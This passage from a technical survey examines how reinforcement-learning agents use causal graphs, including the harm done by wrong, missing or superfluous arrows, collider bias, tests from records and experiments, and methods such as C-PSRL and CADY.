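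Some changes affect nearly every mechanism. Mutti and colleagues give the example of moving underwater, which alters how every object moves but not which variables influence which. The agent then keeps the graph and relearns the parameters. If new software changed the failure rates of all ten computers in the ring from the previous section, the administrator would have to estimate all 320 parameters again but could keep the graph.

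Other agents cause a more serious problem because they can respond to a change of policy. Richens and Everitt note that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that there are no agents in the process that generates the data. Suppose healthy players close to the goal shoot half the time and draw penalties otherwise. Shots always score against unhealthy goalies and never against healthy ones, while drawing a penalty leads to a goal with probability 0.2. If half of the opposing goalies are healthy, the players score with probability 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.35. A modular model keeps the share of healthy goalies fixed, so it predicts that always shooting would raise this probability to 0.5. But if opponents respond by fielding healthy goalies 90% of the time, it falls to 0.1.

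The remedy is to model the response as a mechanism of its own. Ghosh and colleagues separate the physical transition, which depends on everyone's actions, from the other agents' policies, which the user must specify anew for each prediction. In the hockey case, suppose the share of healthy goalies is 0.1 + 0.8x when players shoot a fraction x of the time. The scoring probability is then

x(0.9 − 0.8x) + 0.2(1 − x),

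which is highest at x = 0.44, where it is 0.353. The players' existing habit of shooting half the time was already almost optimal.

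## When the given graph is wrong or incomplete

People and algorithms both make mistakes when they draw causal graphs. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which uses a causal graph to choose experiments, tests four kinds of mistake: a deleted arrow, an added arrow, a reversed arrow and a hidden variable. In its healthcare example, body-mass index influences whether a patient takes aspirin. The learner may receive a graph that lacks this arrow, reverses it or leaves out body-mass index. The harm depends mostly on the kind of mistake.

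### Superfluous arrows

An arrow allows one variable to influence another but does not force it to, so a graph with too many arrows can still represent the true mechanisms, though the agent usually needs more data to learn them. If the administrator's graph of ten computers wrongly gives each computer a fourth computer as a parent, every table grows from 32 rows to 64, and the agent needs about twice as many transitions to fill it. Five unnecessary yes-or-no parents would multiply the rows by 32. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks, which give an irrelevant input a weight near zero if the learner has varied that input often enough.

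*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) measured how much this hurts a planner. In simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables, the planner predicts the results of six candidate actions three steps ahead and rejects any predicted to push a safety variable over its limit. It scores 0 if it has as few violations as a planner that knows the true mechanisms, and 1 if it has as many as a planner that assumes actions change nothing. Training included only actions that set one variable.

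| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Learned sparse graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All arrows present | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Best model without a graph | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Graph over variables that a network invented | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

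Keeping every arrow removed much of the graph's advantage, especially for unfamiliar actions, but the planner still did about as well as the best model without a graph. Choosing the wrong variables hurt performance far more. In the last row, a command to set variable 3 changed the network's third internal number, which may not correspond to the real variable 3.

When a graph is used to identify an effect from confounded records, superfluous arrows can widen the range of possible effects as well as increase the data needed. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two instruments, variables that influence the outcome only through the action. With the correct graph, the effect lies between 0.01 and 0.41. A false arrow from one instrument to the outcome widens the interval to between −0.23 and 0.59, and false arrows from both widen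 it to between −0.35 and 0.67. The wider intervals still contain the correct one, but they include both negative and positive effects, so it is no longer clear whether the action helps or harms.

### Missing arrows and unmarked confounders

A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, and a model that follows the graph cannot represent that influence however much data it gets. Suppose the hockey coach assumes that health does not affect both shooting and scoring. The coach then takes the recorded scoring rate of 1/2 as the effect of an order to shoot, when the true figure is 1/4. More records make the coach more confident in the wrong figure, because its standard error falls from 0.05 after 100 recorded shots to 0.005 after 10,000.

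Mutti and colleagues' paper on causal graph priors distinguishes hidden variables by what they influence. A hidden variable that influences only the current state doesn't harm a transition model if the records include all direct causes of the next state. One that influences both a current variable and a later one makes the problem resemble a POMDP. A hidden variable can also influence several variables at the next step, as when a power cut brings down several computers at once. This violates the assumption that the computers fail independently.

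How a method uses the graph also affects how much a missing arrow matters. *Marginal integration for nonparametric causal inference* (2014) compares adjusting for the action's parents with following every path from the action to the outcome. Following paths was more accurate with the true graph, but the relative performance of adjusting for parents improved as the number of randomly changed arrows grew. Adjustment needs only the action's parents to be roughly right, whereas a single missing arrow can break a path. A planner that simulates several steps through local mechanisms also follows paths, so it is vulnerable to missing arrows in the same way.

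A missing arrow sometimes causes only a small error. In an example from *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024), Z is a fair coin. X copies Z with a small probability ε and is otherwise an independent fair coin, and Y is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1. A learner that omits the arrow from Z to X estimates P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) as (1 − ε)/2 instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.01, the error is 0.005. The correlation between X and Z would reach two standard errors only after about 40,000 observations, so a learner that has to find the correct graph first wastes a lot of data.

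In Madapathi's 20-variable systems, the learned graphs lacked two to four of about 60 arrows. Madapathi attributes the gap between 0.41 and 0.34 in the table to the missing arrows, but they may not be the reason. A version of the model with extra counterfactual training data missed just as many arrows and scored 0.33, and there were only two systems of this size.

An earlier version of the same study reported that its causal model led to 36 times fewer safety violations than a rival model. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run. Its measured distance from the true graph was 8, which had looked like a small error but was the total number of arrows in the true graph. The model had still passed the safety test because every candidate action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so there were no indirect effects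 to predict.

### Adjusting for a collider

Adjusting for every recorded variable can introduce bias, because some of those variables may be colliders. A collider is a variable caused by two others. Its two causes can be unrelated in the population and still be correlated among cases with the same value of the collider.

Suppose a drug has no effect. Half of all patients live far from the hospital, and half are seriously ill, independently of where they live. Patients recover if and only if they are mildly ill. Doctors prescribe the drug to three quarters of the patients from far away, who cannot easily return for other treatment, and to a quarter of those from nearby. When patients arrive, the hospital decides to keep them overnight if they live far away or are seriously ill. It records overnight stays, prescriptions and recoveries, but not distance or severity.

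Half of the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it, so the raw records give the right answer. Adjusting for overnight stays gives a wrong one:

| | Share of patients | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kept overnight | 3/4 | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| Adjusted average | | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The useless drug now appears to raise the recovery rate by 17 percentage points. Overnight patients from nearby must be seriously ill, because otherwise the hospital would have sent them home. They also seldom get the drug, so most overnight patients without a prescription are seriously ill.

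Time order doesn't reveal that adjusting for the overnight stay is harmful, because the hospital decides on the stay before the doctor prescribes anything. The path prescription ← distance → overnight stay ← severity → recovery is blocked until someone conditions on the overnight stay. Adjusting for distance as well would remove the bias, because distance is the only cause of the prescription apart from chance. An analyst whose graph leaves out distance and severity, and shows the overnight stay as a cause of both prescription and recovery, would make the harmful adjustment. The rule that superfluous arrows only increase the amount of data needed therefore depends on the graph having no other errors.

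### What records can test

Missing arrows in a causal graph imply independences, some of which can be tested against records. In the scurvy example, fruit influences vitamin C intake, which influences scurvy. The missing arrow from fruit to scurvy implies that eating fruit does not predict scurvy among people with the same vitamin C intake, so the graph is wrong if fruit does predict scurvy in that group.

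Even if the independence holds, other graphs that imply it remain possible. One is the reversed chain, in which scurvy influences vitamin C intake, which in turn influences fruit eating. Another is a graph in which vitamin C intake influences both of the other variables. According to *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Luczkow, 2020), two graphs without hidden variables imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose causes are not directly connected. Time stamps remove this ambiguity if every arrow runs from one time step to a later one.

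A graph that connects every pair of variables implies no independences, so no set of frequencies can contradict it. The coach's records contain closeness to the goal, shots and goals. A graph with arrows from closeness to shots, from closeness to goals, and from shots to goals fits these records perfectly, even though it leaves out health. In general, observation alone cannot rule out a hidden confounder.

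An additional assumption sometimes makes a test possible. Suppose drug shortages affect patients only by changing who gets a prescription. If there is no confounder, patients with a prescription should recover equally often during a shortage and at other times. A confounder can make the rates differ, for instance when doctors reserve scarce supplies for healthier patients. A difference shows that something is wrong with the graph, but the cause could be a confounder or some other way that shortages harm patients.

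Algorithms that learn graphs from data face further problems. If X and Z are fair coins and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, Y is independent of X alone and of Z alone. As Mutti and colleagues point out, any test that checks them one at a time will miss both causes. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, note that errors accumulate when an algorithm chooses each test based on the results of earlier ones. Other algorithms rely on untestable assumptions about the mechanisms or on settings the analyst has to choose. Padh and colleagues conclude that causal discovery is not yet reliable enough for common use.

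### What experiments add

Setting a variable removes the arrows that point into it and keeps the arrows that point out of it. Suppose researchers give vitamin C tablets to randomly chosen people. If scurvy becomes rarer among them and their fruit eating does not change, only the original graph fits the results. According to *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), experiments determine a graph without hidden variables if, for every arrow, at least one experiment sets exactly one of the two variables it connects. Vitamin C is at one end of both arrows, so one experiment is enough here.

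Experiments can also reveal confounders. If the coach orders 100 shots from close range, the graph without health predicts about 50 goals, with a standard deviation of 5, but the players will score about 25. This result refutes the graph, which no number of match records could do, though it does not identify the missing variable. The experiment also gives the coach a direct estimate of how often ordered shots from close range score, so the coach no longer needs a graph for that question. A corrected graph would still help with instructions that the coach has not tried.

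### Starting from a partial graph

Experts may know some arrows and be unsure about the rest. Doctors know, for instance, that diabetes affects glucose levels, but not everything that affects a patient's condition. Mutti and colleagues designed an algorithm for this situation, C-PSRL. It extends the posterior sampling that Osband and Van Roy used with a known graph to beliefs about the graph itself. The agent starts with a list of known arrows and an upper limit Z on the number of parents of any variable, and then proceeds as follows:

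1. For each state variable, it lists every set of at most Z parents that contains the known ones, and gives all of these sets the same probability.
2. For each set, it starts with uniform beliefs about the entries in the corresponding probability table.
3. Before each episode, it draws one set of parents for every variable, and then draws the tables for those sets.
4. It computes the best policy for the resulting factored MDP and follows it for one episode.
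5. It updates its beliefs about the tables and the sets. Sets that predicted the transitions well become more probable.

In the main experiment, each of the six state variables had nine possible parents, at most five of them real. If two parents of each variable are known, 64 possible parent sets remain per variable, which combine into 64⁶, or about 69 billion, possible graphs. But the agent can keep a separate list of 64 sets for each variable, because every arrow runs forward in time and no combination of sets can form a cycle.

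The average regret over problems drawn from the agent's initial beliefs is at most of the order of

(H^(5/2) N^(1+Z/2) n + √(H 2^(d−η))) √K,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here K is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, n the number of state variables, d the number of possible parents, N the number of values a variable can take, and η the number of parents known in advance for every variable. The first term in the brackets is the cost of learning the tables, and the second is the cost of finding the graph. One more known parent for every variable halves 2^(d−η).

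Over 500 episodes in randomly generated problems, C-PSRL with two known parents per variable had much lower regret than posterior sampling without a graph, and came close to a version given the complete graph. In a simulated taxi task on a 5 × 5 grid, C-PSRL found a good policy, while the version without a graph was still losing reward at a constant rate after 400 episodes.

A further experiment varied the number of known parents from one to four and found no significant effect on regret. The problem was too small for the regret from finding the graph to matter. With H = 100, the first term in the formula's brackets is about 6.8 million, and the second is only 113 when two parents are known. The result also suggests that C-PSRL's advantage came mainly from knowing that each variable has few parents, and much less from knowing which ones.

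The guarantee requires every supplied arrow to be real. If an expert adds a false one, every set on the agent's list contains it. The agent can still learn that this parent has no influence, but if the variable already has Z true parents, the most a set can hold, every set must leave out a true one. It is therefore better to set Z too high than too low. Mutti and colleagues leave the effect of wrong prior knowledge to future work.

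They also prove that a graph drawn at random from a long enough run will, with high probability, contain all the true arrows. This assumes that leaving out any true arrow would noticeably reduce the best achievable reward. The graph may still contain unnecessary arrows, which matter less.

### Planning with several graphs

*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* gives each possible arrow its own probability. Its method, CADY, first trains a network in which every input can influence every output. It then measures how strongly each output relies on each input and converts these measurements into probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98. A second network predicts the next state using only the arrows in a randomly drawn graph. Each prediction uses a new draw, so the planner's simulations cover many graphs.

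With a single fixed graph, performance was 3.2% lower at balancing a pole and 5.8% lower at pushing an object with a robot arm. When one sensor froze partway through a trial, CADY's performance also fell less than that of PETS, an ordinary ensemble of models. The drop was 1.6 percentage points smaller in the pole task and 6.1 points smaller in the pushing task.

These results do not show that CADY's arrows are causal. Randomly removing inputs is a standard way to make a neural network robust, and this alone might explain the results, because the experiments did not test removing inputs without using the learned probabilities. A network can also rely heavily on an input that is not a cause, such as the brake light. The paper describes the method as drawing on causal theory without strictly following it.

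Averaging over graphs can also hide differences between the effects they imply. Padh and colleagues instead calculate the smallest and largest effect over all plausible graphs. The analyst lists the arrows that certainly exist and those that certainly do not, and an optimisation program searches the remaining graphs. In the useless-drug example, an analyst who is unsure whether to adjust for overnight stays would get a range from 0 to 0.17. The method assumes no hidden variables, so it does not replace the earlier bounds for confounded actions.

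### Arrows that depend on the state

Even a correct graph can be too dense to be useful, as with the billiard balls earlier. Luczkow makes the same argument about a box of colliding spheres, and so uses one network to predict the graph for the current state and another to predict the next state from that graph.

In a test with 15 spheres, the prediction loss was 397 with the true graphs and about 645 with the learned ones. The network that predicted the graphs soon stopped improving. Luczkow suspects this was because most spheres keep moving in a straight line, so a model that ignores collisions is usually right.

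Zhao and colleagues consider a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked. In their model, a network assigns each state to one of a small number of groups, and each group has its own graph with its own arrow probabilities. The agent receives extra reward for visiting states where the arrows are uncertain. It then changes one variable and checks how this affects its predictions of the others.

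The grouping is provably identifiable, up to the names of the groups, assuming that a graph learned from pooled data contains every arrow found in any group. In practice, using too few groups hurt performance, but using too many did little harm.

One test used a simulated system of objects whose causal graph depends on their state. With two variables corrupted by noise, the new method predicted 63% of outcomes correctly in unfamiliar states, compared with 58% for an earlier method with state-dependent graphs and 36% for a method that learns one fixed graph. Their average rewards were 14.7, 14.0 and 9.4, respectively. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in the new method's accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence for letting the graph depend on the state, but weaker evidence for the new way of exploring. Zhao and colleagues point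 out that real experiments cost money and that an agent may be unable to reach some states.

### Whether the graph is worth the effort

Deng and colleagues concede that acquiring a causal model can be harder than learning the best policy directly, which may cancel out any reduction in the data needed. This objection has some support in practice, since the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports no known real-world deployment of an online reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a causal graph to learn faster. The objection is most convincing when the agent can explore easily and sees the whole state, because there is then no confounding for the graph to correct.

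The objection to relying on a given graph is weaker when people already know much of the graph. For example, the administrator of a computer network can get the arrows from the wiring diagram. Experts can also supply only the arrows they are sure of, as in C-PSRL. The same knowledge can be used for many tasks in the same environment. In *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025), users supply diagrams of how events depend on each other over time. These diagrams have to be correct but may be redundant. Adding a redundant diagram made the state space five times as large, but the agent still learned faster than without causal knowledge.

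When the records are confounded and experiments are impossible, learning the policy directly is not a real alternative, because the policy would inherit the bias in the records. But a cautious graph also helps least in this situation. Identifying an effect usually depends on ruling out some influences, and Padh and colleagues observe that experts hesitate to rule one out with certainty. In the earlier front-door example, doctors who cannot rule out that patients benefit from the comfort of being treated have to add an arrow from prescription to recovery, and the records then no longer identify the effect. The hospital can only bound the effect unless it can run a trial.
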